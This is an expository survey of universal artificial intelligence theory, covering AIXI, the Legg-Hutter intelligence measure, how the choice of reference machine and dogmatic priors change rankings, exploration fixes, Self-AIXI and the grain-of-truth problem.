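Suppose only the two environments with K = 3 and K = 5 existed. Before any observations, AIXI would give them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Suppose also that going left earns 0.5 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while going right earns 0.3 in the first and 1 in the second. Going left earns 0.40 on average, and going right earns 0.44. AIXI would go right, although left is better in the environment it considers four times as likely.

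AIXI and the measure use the same weights, so AIXI's top score is not an independent discovery about intelligence. The measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had defined to match AIXI's equations. The results about AIXI's performance in individual environments are more informative. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes two of these results, both due to Hutter, as the strongest known for a completely general agent.

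AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such an agent would have a higher weighted total than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI has the highest possible total. The same argument applies to the best agent under any other set of positive weights, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer the universal prior. It is also easy to satisfy. In the worked example, neither A nor B beats the other in both environments, so both would be Pareto optimal if they were the only agents.

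The second result concerns learning. In some classes of environments, a single agent can approach the best possible average reward in every member of the class. Hutter proved that, for such a class, an agent that follows AIXI's rule with a prior over the class will do so too. The result covers, for example, a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where the agent can always go back to a machine it has neglected. More generally, it covers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Legg identifies in his thesis which well-known classes qualify.

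Permanent mistakes make such learning impossible elsewhere. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a room that gives rewards forever and the other to a room that never gives any, and it cannot leave either room. A second environment has the same doors but with the rooms swapped. The agent cannot know in advance which environment it is in, so no agent can do as well as possible in both. The class of all computable environments contains both, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI, whose prior covers the whole class, will behave optimally in every environment.

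The theorem also does not limit how long learning takes. Legg reports that results as strong as Solomonoff's bound for prediction are impossible for agents in some settings and remained open in others. An agent rewarded only after entering the correct 20-digit binary password, for instance, may need about a million attempts. A predictor watching someone type the password sees each digit after predicting it, and by Solomonoff's bound the extra 20 bits of complexity add only about 14 to the limit on its total error.

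AIXI exists only as a mathematical function, so its score is an upper bound for agents that could run on a computer. For every computable agent, there is also an environment in which it does badly but AIXI need not. The environment's program can contain a copy of the agent's program, use it to predict the agent's next action, and reward only a different action. (If the agent acts at random, the environment can reward its least likely action.) This program is only slightly longer than the agent's, so an agent with a program of 1,000 bits does badly in some environment of not much more than 1,000 bits. This has a tiny effect on the agent's score, because the environment's weight is close to 2^(−1,000) or less. Legg and Hutter knew of no general theorem that gives a tighter upper bound for computable agents.

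### Mixtures of agents

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) combines agents by lottery. The lottery picks one member of a group at the start, with fixed probabilities, and that member acts for the whole interaction. In any environment, the combination's expected reward is then the average of the members' expected rewards, weighted by those probabilities. The Legg-Hutter measure is a weighted sum of expected rewards across environments, so the combination's score is the same weighted average of the members' scores. An even mixture of A and B from the worked example would have an expected reward of 0.7 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, for a score of about 0.103, halfway between theirs.

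The difficulty is that a policy in this model is only a function from histories to probabilities. It has nowhere to store the result of a lottery. Alexander and colleagues solve this by letting the mixture infer from its own past actions which member it is likely to be:

probability of action *a* after *h* = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(h, a) / Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(h)

Here wᵢ is member *i*'s probability of winning the lottery, and Pᵢ(h) is the probability that the member would have taken all the actions in *h*, given what it observed.

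Suppose a mixture has two members, each with weight 1/2. One always goes left, and the other chooses by a fair coin toss. The mixture first goes left with probability 3/4. If it does, it is twice as likely to be the first member as the second, so the probability of going left again rises to 5/6. Once it goes right, it can only be the second member, so it goes left with probability 1/2 from then on.

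A new lottery in every cycle would produce a different agent, and the averaging rule would fail. For example, if an environment gives reward only when the agent repeats the same action a hundred times, "always left" and "always right" both earn the full reward, and so does their mixture. An agent that chose between them afresh in every cycle would almost never earn it. The rule also doesn't apply to a team whose members share information or divide up the work, because such a team can outperform its best member and a mixture never can.

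If agents are points in a space, mixtures fill in the line between any two of them, and the score changes at a steady rate along it. A few consequences follow:

- **Scores have no gaps.** If one agent scores 0.2 and another 0.3, some mixture of the two has each score in between. The measure therefore offers no natural boundary between intelligent and unintelligent agents.
- **Randomness never gives an agent an edge.** An agent that goes left half the time at some point is an even mixture of one that goes left 51% of the time there and one that goes left 49% of the time. It cannot score higher than both. Alexander and colleagues use this to prove that any agent that scores strictly higher than all agents close to it must be deterministic in every situation that it can reach. The proof relies on an environment that responds only to the agent's actions and cannot read its program.
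- **Some sets of agents are impossible to single out by reward.** No environment pays every deterministic agent more than every agent that randomises, for example. A mixture of "always left" and "always right" randomises, yet it earns at least as much as the worse of the two.

Alexander and colleagues also consider rewards that can be negative, and pair each agent with an opposite that treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. An even mixture of the two behaves the same if rewards and punishments are swapped. If a measure gives every agent with this property a score of zero, the averaging rule implies that an agent and its opposite have equal and opposite scores. They suggest that this symmetry is desirable when choosing a reference machine.

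Environments can be mixed in the same way. For a broad family of measures, including Legg and Hutter's up to a constant factor, Alexander and colleagues prove that there is a single environment in which an agent's expected reward equals its score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the Legg-Hutter score in the same terms, as the value that a policy achieves in the universal mixture. The "wide range of environments" can therefore be replaced by one environment that starts by picking one of the others at random, without revealing which, and an agent's score depends on the probabilities used for that choice.

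### An objection to the odds

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret in very different ways. They add that arguments for simplicity in machine learning mostly concern how much computing a method needs and how well it generalises, and do not depend on the truth being simple.

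Dominitz and Manski are mainly concerned with questions that more data of the same kind will never settle. Suppose 100 people receive a survey, 60 answer, and 30 of these say yes. The share of all 100 who would say yes could be anything from 30% to 70%. A survey of 100,000 people with the same response rate and split leaves the same range. Researchers often assume that those who didn't answer resemble those who did, which gives 50%, but nothing in the data supports this. Dominitz and Manski object for the same reason to placing a subjective prior on the missing answers when there is no credible basis for choosing one.

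The universal prior would also produce a definite estimate here. Solomonoff's bound would not guarantee that the estimate is accurate, because it limits only errors about what the predictor later observes, and nobody ever observes the missing answers. An agent's equivalent of a missing answer is the reward it would have received for a different action. It can often try that action later, as with the slot machines, but with the two doors it must rely on its prior.

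In decision theory, one avoids using a prior for as long as possible. The first step is to discard any option that does no better than some other option in every possible environment and worse in at least one. According to Dominitz and Manski, there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, and there are at most reasonable ways. In the worked example, the first step eliminates neither A nor B. One standard rule then compares the worst cases and favours B, because B's expected score is never below 0.5, while A's may be as low as 0.1. Another compares how far each agent might fall short of the other, and it also favours B, which falls short by at most 0.4, while A may fall short by 0.8. Since both rules favour B, A ranks as more intelligent only because of the weights the prior gives to the environments.

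The objection that complexity is vague is weaker, because Kolmogorov complexity is well defined once someone has fixed the reference machine, although the choice of machine brings back some of the disagreement. Dominitz and Manski also point out that nature contains both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to galaxies and from single people to nations. But Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a rule, and a short rule can generate very elaborate structures.

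Legg and Hutter could also treat the weights as part of a definition and make no claim about which environments are likely. The theorems about AIXI and mixtures would still hold, but a high score would be poor evidence that an agent will succeed in the real world, unless someone showed that the real world resembles a typical draw from the prior.

### Early attempts at a practical test

Ordinary IQ tests are a poor substitute for the measure. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes how Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well as a person on such tests. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had introduced the C-test, in which the test-taker finds the missing item in sequences of known complexity. One question, with a complexity of 12, is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _". The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between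 the series a, z, y, x and the series a, c, e, g. The C-test measures complexity using Levin's computable substitute for K. Legg and Hutter regarded it as the only formal definition that had so far led to a usable test, but criticised it for being passive, since nothing the test-taker does affects the next question.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive test for animals, people and machines of any speed. The test uses a small sample of environments and allows limited time in each, so an examiner would learn little about an agent from many of the possible environments. They therefore require environments that distinguish between agents, react immediately to actions and have balanced expected scores. Their "anytime" test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level. The examiner can stop it at any moment and still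 have an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do, so the result is not simply an approximation to the Legg-Hutter measure.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stay closer to the original formula. They generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and average the rewards an agent collects. They call this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The formula's weights are unnecessary because random sampling already favours short programs. The method also avoids calculating the complexity of any environment. The C-test required running over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program with 15 symbols.

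Legg and Veness's reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. They discard programs that exceed 1,000 steps of computation in any cycle, since they cannot tell which would eventually finish. One bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Trials have a fixed length and count all rewards equally, instead of limiting total reward as Legg and Hutter did.

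They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored zero as expected.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action.
4. Q(λ), which passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
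5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness concluded that its complex model of the world is slow to learn but eventually the most powerful. When they let MC-AIXI search further before each action, its score rose consistently. Using more of its history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

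The ranking matched Legg and Veness's expectations, and they took this as a sign that the theory behaves sensibly when approximated. This is fairly weak evidence, because all the agents were reinforcement learning programs or simple baselines, and the two researchers had searched for the settings that gave most of them their best scores. Almost 40% of the environments also had programs of only ten symbols or fewer. Those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with around 30 already seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

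The choice of environments can greatly affect how agents compare. Legg and Veness report that when Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested humans and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with random transitions between states, the humans did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are well suited to patterns of this kind. In their own test, the results were similar when they changed the number of symbols or the order of the output, but all of these were variations on BF, the only reference machine they had tried.

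## How the choice of reference machine changes the verdict

A different reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. In the worked example with two environments, A did better in the one of 3 bits and B in the one of 5 bits, but another machine could swap these complexities:

| Complexities | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A's better environment 3 bits, B's 5 bits | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116 | 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.091 |
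| A's better environment 5 bits, B's 3 bits | 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 ≈ 0.041 | 0.5/32 + 0.9/8 ≈ 0.128 |

B now scores three times as high as A, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The invariance theorem allows this because it only limits changes in description length to the length of an interpreter, which is usually far more than two bits.

### Why predictors recover and agents may not

Changing the machine raises the limit on a predictor's total error by only a bounded amount. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the limit on the total probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to wrong digits when predicting a deterministic sequence rises by at most 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, over an infinite run. The predictor receives the correct next digit regardless of its prediction, so a hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts wrongly.

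An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own actions, but generally not the rewards it would have received for others. If its prior gives a high probability to a red button ending all reward, AIXI will leave the button alone and never find out that it is harmless, even though all its predictions about what it does see may be correct. Laurent Orseau disproved a conjecture, described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment.

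### How to build a bad prior

Leike and Hutter's constructions rely on being able to move most of a universal prior's weight to one favoured environment. We can multiply all the weights in any universal prior by 0.1 and give the remaining 0.9 to an environment that the prior already covers. Every environment still has a positive weight and the weights still add up to at most one, so the result is also a universal prior. A matching reference machine needs only a short code for the favoured environment and a few extra bits in front of every other program.

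Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. Let P be a computable policy. The version in Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, works as follows when the original prior keeps a weight of 0.1:

1. As long as the agent acts as P would, the favoured environment gives the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the original mixture.
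2. If the agent ever departs from P, the favoured environment gives a reward of zero for ever.
3. While the agent follows P, both make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so their weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1.
4. With future reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from P is worth at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

AIXI therefore follows P whenever P's expected reward is above 0.1. Suppose P always plays the left of two slot machines, which pays 0.3 on average, while the right one pays 0.9. Even if the original mixture predicted the 0.9 correctly, AIXI would value a switch at only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it would play the left machine forever. A single win on the right would refute the favoured environment, but AIXI calculates that it would lose more reward by trying the right machine than it would gain. This calculation is correct, and more computing power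 would not help AIXI.

The dogma can even make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the task is to predict binary digits for a reward of 1 per correct digit, and P gets only every third digit right. AIXI then also gets a third of them right, while random guessing would get half. AIXI does better if it maximizes only the next reward, because it soon expects almost no reward from following P on the digits that P gets wrong, so it has little to lose by departing from P there.

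The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The prior's reference machine first reads *m* random bits, one for each step, and swaps the buttons' effects at every step where the bit is 1. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both buttons always have the same chance of producing either effect. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is rather contrived, since all its programs are longer than *m* bits and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

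Leike adds a third construction for AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that searches for proofs about how well policies will do. His "Gödel prior" makes the necessary proofs unavailable, so AIXItl never acts.

### Consequences for the Legg-Hutter measure

For every computable policy, there is a machine on which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy earns, in every environment. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that the Legg-Hutter ranking can come out almost any way:

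- **AIXI can score close to the minimum.** The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward. A finite table can store what this agent does in the early steps, which account for nearly all the discounted reward, so some computable policy scores almost as low. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about that policy, AIXI does too when the original machine sets the score.
- **AIXI can also fail without any change to its own prior.** Give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward. By this measure AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
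- **Any chosen computable policy can score close to the maximum.** This includes the policy of doing nothing.

If a measure of the second kind makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action, deterministic agents score close to either 0 or 1. Only agents that randomise their first action can score in between.

Pareto optimality involves no weights, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. Suppose a rival did at least as well as some policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two would have to act differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward forever if the agent takes the policy's action and none if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Also, if two deterministic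 agents ever act differently in the same situation, some reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, because a reference machine can give almost all the weight to an environment of this kind.

These results show that no proof that AIXI performs well can cover all universal machines. But the machines were designed to produce these results, so the results don't show that AIXI would do badly on a machine chosen for ordinary reasons. *From AGI to ASI* maintains that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles may justify giving more weight to shorter programs, but they don't determine which language the programs are written in. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

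### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Some restrictions on the machine are easy to defend. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1 and pairs every environment with a mirror image that reverses the sign of each reward. It calls a machine symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image.

Alexander and Hutter can make any universal machine symmetric if the encoding of histories meets a mild technical condition. They start every program with a bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards, as Legg and Veness did in their test. The reversal applies both to the rewards in the history the program reads and to the rewards it outputs. Flipping the bit therefore turns a program for any environment into an equally long program for its mirror image.

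On a symmetric machine, every agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero. Consider an agent that always goes left and collects 0.6 in some environment of 4 bits. It behaves the same in the mirror image, where it collects −0.6. Both environments have weight 1/16, so the two rewards cancel. If the mirror image needed one more bit, its weight would be 1/32, and the agent would gain 0.6/16 − 0.6/32, or about 0.019, without any skill. Alexander and Hutter point out that on an asymmetric machine, every agent gets a positive score if the simplest environment by far is one that gives a total reward of 1 whatever the agent does.

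Symmetry prevents the do-nothing policy from getting a high score, but it still leaves many machines to choose from. For example, one could take a machine on which chess is very easy to program and make it symmetric. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this freedom may be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence, and a chess-friendly machine would measure one of them. They also show how to use the same technique to make a machine that doesn't depend on the names of the actions, though each such condition removes only one kind of bias that somebody has already thought of.

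Under symmetry, agents that reliably collect punishments get negative scores, although losing consistently can take as much skill as winning. A person who answers every question in a true-or-false test wrongly, for example, must know the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure, which gives agents credit for pushing rewards far in either direction. No choice of machine can settle which measure to use, because that depends on what "intelligence" should mean.

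### The search for a natural machine

Leike says that the machines behind the bad priors should count as unnatural, and asks what other conditions a natural machine should satisfy. One proposal requires that a candidate machine and a trusted reference machine can each run the other using a short interpreter. This limits how much a designer can shorten the programs of strange environments.

The limit would exclude dogmas about complicated policies but allow dogmas about simple ones. In the example, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes only 4 extra bits, since 0.1 is a little more than 2⁻⁴. The interpreter for the other direction has to include descriptions of the original machine, the policy P and the number 0.1. Describing P takes many bits if P is complicated, but very few if P is "always play left". The limit would also exclude the indifference prior for an agent with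 a lifetime of a million steps, because the interpreter that runs the original machine on the altered one has a million bits. Applying the limit still requires a reference machine that everyone trusts.

A more ambitious proposal tries to do without a trusted machine. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, a paper by Müller that Leike dates to 2010, starts from an ordinary universal machine and a random string of a million bits. It then defines a bad machine that prints the whole string if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the bad machine runs the ordinary machine on the rest. The string has a probability above one half on the bad machine. The bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs the million-bit string to imitate the bad one.

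Müller's idea was to let the machines imitate one another at random. After a universal machine reads a bit, it treats the remaining input exactly as some machine would, possibly a different one, so feeding it random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. The walk would move easily from the bad machine to the ordinary one and hardly ever back. If the share of time it spent at each machine converged in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight, and the weighted average over all machines would give a universal prior that didn't depend on any one of them.

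He proved that the walk does not settle down. One can define an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where each Mᵢ reads *i* bits. If they are all zeros, it starts to act as the ordinary machine, and otherwise it acts as the next machine in the chain. The chance of staying in the chain for ever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

The walk can therefore leave M₁ and never return, so there are no long-run shares to use as weights. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus that copies itself with slight changes.

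Some smaller collections of machines do have long-run shares. For example, one can require every machine in the collection to reset to the same universal machine whenever a particular string appears in its input. But one must again choose a collection, because renaming all the outputs of any collection that works by a computable one-to-one rule produces another that works equally well. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. A physicist might write down the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the same state can have a different complexity in each format.

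From this he concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk, and he argues for the broader conclusion by analogy. Someone could still have an independent reason to prefer one encoding of the world over another, but that reason cannot come from a proposal that treats all encodings alike.

### Exploration as a repair

One can change how the agent uses its prior instead of looking for a better one. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little beyond its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior.

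Thompson sampling, first developed for slot-machine problems, forces the agent to explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then updates its probabilities and draws again. With the dogmatic prior from the slot-machine example, about one draw in ten would give an environment without the punishment. If each such draw led the agent to try the right-hand machine, the chance that it had still not done so after 50 draws would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Once the agent won there, it would stop believing in the punishment.

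*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, for any countable class of environments and any prior that gives each of them some weight, the agent's expected future reward converges on average to the best possible. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. Leike describes another agent, BayesExp, that explores for a while whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. It also approaches optimal behaviour regardless of the reference machine, but only on average over time, which is a weaker guarantee.

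The guarantee is of limited use where some mistakes are permanent. In the slot-machine example, an agent with the dogmatic prior cannot tell whether the punishment is real. If the punishment is not real, AIXI loses by obeying and Thompson sampling gains by testing. If it is real, AIXI is right to obey, and Thompson sampling will eventually depart from P and lose everything. Leike states the general result in a sentence he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An agent in a trap satisfies the definition of optimality because all its remaining actions are equally bad. The definition also ignores any finite period, so an agent can behave badly for a billion steps and still meet it.

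*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) reduces the danger by handing exploration to mentors. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first *T* grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3, so the fraction of steps left to mentors approaches zero. However, the method still requires mentors, and one of its guarantees depends on how much weight the agent's prior gives to the true environment, which varies with the reference machine.

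Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the prior to environments where no mistake is permanent, such as the ergodic Markov decision processes in Hutter's learning theorem. Leike notes that no dogmatic weighting can then stop the agent from learning to act optimally, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time passes. But the agent's designer must know in advance that the world is of this kind, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming it is computable.

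### Neth's dilemma

Even for prediction, where the choice of machine matters least, it is hard in practice to make the results independent of that choice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers the two standard objections to Solomonoff's method. The first is that the predictions depend on the machine. Defenders reply that the predictions from any two machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. The second is that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that it can be approximated.

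Neth argues that one can't give both replies at once, because the computable approximations need not converge. His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor that gives probabilities for the next digit, Putnam's construction builds a sequence that starts with 0 and then adds a 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. But from the second digit on, the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so it assigns the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

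Different predictors can have different blind spots. A predictor that treats every digit as a fair coin toss has the endless sequence of zeros as its blind spot, while another might be certain of zeros from the start. If only zeros arrive, the first will always assign the next zero a probability of 50%, and the second 100%. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers the general case. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data.

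If we accepted only approximations that rule out exactly the same sequences, they would converge. But they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

The best reply, which Neth credits to a referee, is that an approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities. An agent may hold Solomonoff's prior and use a program to estimate the prior's implications, just as someone can believe a theory whose consequences they can only calculate roughly. If two programs give different estimates, at least one estimate is inaccurate, but the prior is unaffected. Neth accepts that this reply would escape the dilemma if an agent could hold an uncomputable prior, but he doubts that any physical agent can.

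His doubt is reasonable for machines. Even if a designer has a program search longer before each prediction, so that its estimates keep improving, the program and its schedule of search times still form one computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. Saying that this system holds the uncomputable prior would not change any of its predictions. However, Neth proves only that convergence is not guaranteed. A blind spot is a sequence built from the predictor's own program, much like an environment that contains a copy of an agent in order to defeat it. Two good approximations might still agree on every sequence they are likely to encounter, but that agreement would have to be shown for the particular approximations and data.

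### What holds on every machine

*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a strict test to theories built on the universal prior, counting only predictions that hold for every universal machine. Some claims about agents pass the same test. On any machine, the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, and AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its actions. No computable agent reaches the highest Legg-Hutter score, but some come arbitrarily close.

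The choice of reference machine can change how particular agents rank, whether AIXI acts well, and what probability the next event gets after a fixed amount of data. A difference of a few bits between machines can be enough. Someone who has chosen a machine can check whether a ranking also holds under other common programming languages, which would be some evidence that it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one of them. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence is less sensitive to the choice. It changes by at most a constant when the machine changes, although that can still reverse the order of two agents whose scores are close.

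## Priors over policies, and agents that are part of their world

An agent can use a universal prior over environments to predict the world. An observer can use a universal prior over policies in the same way to predict an agent. Each computable policy π starts with a weight ω(π) of 2^(−K(π)). The universal mixture over policies, ζ, averages the predictions of all of them:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h)

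After the agent takes an action, the observer multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave it:

ω(π | ha) = ω(π | h) π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

In the thermostat's room, for example, eight policies turn the heat on or off based only on whether the room is cold, warm or hot. Suppose that "always on" and "always off" have 3-bit programs and the other six have 6-bit programs, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/64 each, respectively. An observer sees the heat go on in a cold room. This rules out the four policies that would have left it off, and "always on" now has a probability of 8/11, or 73%. The room then becomes warm and the heat goes off. This leaves two policies, which differ only in what they do when the room is hot. Both keep the room alternating between cold and warm, so the observer never finds out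 which one is running.

If the agent's policy is computable, Solomonoff's bound limits the observer's total error in predicting the agent's actions. As in the example, the bound covers only the situations that the agent reaches.

A policy drawn at random from the prior would probably be short, because very long policies have little combined weight.

The draw does not favour policies that collect reward. Four of the eight thermostat policies leave the heat off in a cold room and never earn anything. If all eight were equally likely, a randomly drawn policy would earn 0.24 per cycle on average, and the chance of drawing the best policy, which earns 0.65, would be one in 8. With the weights above, rescaled to add up to one, the average falls to 0.18 and the chance to one in 22, because "always off" alone has a probability of 36%.

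A capable policy doesn't need a long program. A planner that searches through many models of the world might take only a few thousand bits, because K measures program length, not running time. But a policy that repeats one action forever takes only ten or twenty bits, so the prior gives it far more weight. The prior includes every computable agent, but capable ones are very rare under it.

### An agent that predicts itself

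An agent can also apply a policy mixture to its own actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that does this. It keeps one mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and another over policies, which it updates on what it has done so far. It then chooses

aₖ = arg max_a Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_μ w(μ | h) V(π, μ | h, a)

AIXI takes a maximum over policies to find the best possible plan for the whole future. Self-AIXI takes an average over policies instead. It compares only its possible next actions, and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its policy mixture predicts.

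Self-AIXI can still improve its behaviour over time this way. Suppose the policy mixture predicts that the agent will go left with probability 60% and right with probability 40%, and that going left is worth 0.5 and going right 0.8. The predicted behaviour is worth 0.62 on average. Self-AIXI goes right because that action is worth more, and the best action is always worth at least as much as the average. The mixture then learns from this choice and predicts better actions in future, which changes the value of the actions that lead to them.

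Catt and colleagues wanted to explain a method that already worked in the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search for good moves and train a neural network to predict what the search will find, so that later searches can build on earlier ones. In experiments, a computable approximation of their agent, Self-AIXI, did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

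They also argue that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. Their argument has several conditions:

- The class of environments contains the true one.
- The class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Its expected shortfall compared with AIXI may be greater after the worst possible next action than after its own next action, but only by a factor below 1/γ, where γ is the discount applied to each cycle of delay. With γ = 0.95, the limit is about 1.05.
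- For the result to cover reward in the true environment, and not only reward averaged over the environment mixture, the agent's predictions of what would happen if it switched to AIXI's policy must also become accurate.

To show that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy can, they add a condition on how good the predicted behaviour is. They had not found any interesting classes that satisfy this condition as well as the others.

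An agent can keep avoiding a good option because it wrongly predicts what it would do after taking it. Imagine a machine with two buttons and a closed box. Button A gives a reward of 1. Button B gives no reward but opens the box. Pressing A in the next cycle then gives a reward of 10, while pressing B again closes the box and gives nothing. Suppose the agent knows all this, but its policy mixture gives a weight of 0.9 to a policy that always presses A when the box is closed and B when it is open, and 0.1 to the agent's actual policy. Opening the box then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1 over two cycles, against 2 for pressing A twice, so the agent keeps pressing A. Both policies press A when the box is closed, so their weights never change, and the agent never learns that it would have pressed A with the box open. AIXI would open the box at once. The agent's prior is dogmatic, like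 those that Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI, except that the dogma concerns the agent's own future behaviour.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* reports that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by having Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. In the example, the agent would sometimes open the box by accident, take the 10 and learn what it does with open boxes. Its expected future reward then eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible in every environment in the class, with the margin depending on how often it explores. The repaired result no longer requires the agent to be sensible off-policy, but the agent's policy must still belong to its own policy class.

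The same proof technique works for AIQI, the agent that predicts its future rewards without modelling the environment. Unlike AIXI, AIQI has a weakness when it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it then estimates how well each action turns out when that policy makes all the later choices. Similarly, a beginner who learned chess openings only from other beginners' games would learn how well each opening works when beginners play the rest of the game.

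### The grain-of-truth problem

It is hard to put an agent's policy in its own policy class. The natural class is all computable policies, but Self-AIXI's actions depend on the mixture over that class, which no program can compute. Its policy is therefore generally not computable and falls outside the class.

Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the mixture. This can change the actions that Self-AIXI chooses, and the added policy is then no longer Self-AIXI's policy. A mixture, by contrast, can be added to the class it averages over without changing, because averaging a mixture with itself gives the same mixture.

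Game theorists met this difficulty in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another during an infinitely repeated game. They showed that players learn to predict each other if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A class containing only the strategies of a single equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, satisfies this trivially, but then the players have nothing to learn. Researchers proved a series of impossibility results for larger classes.

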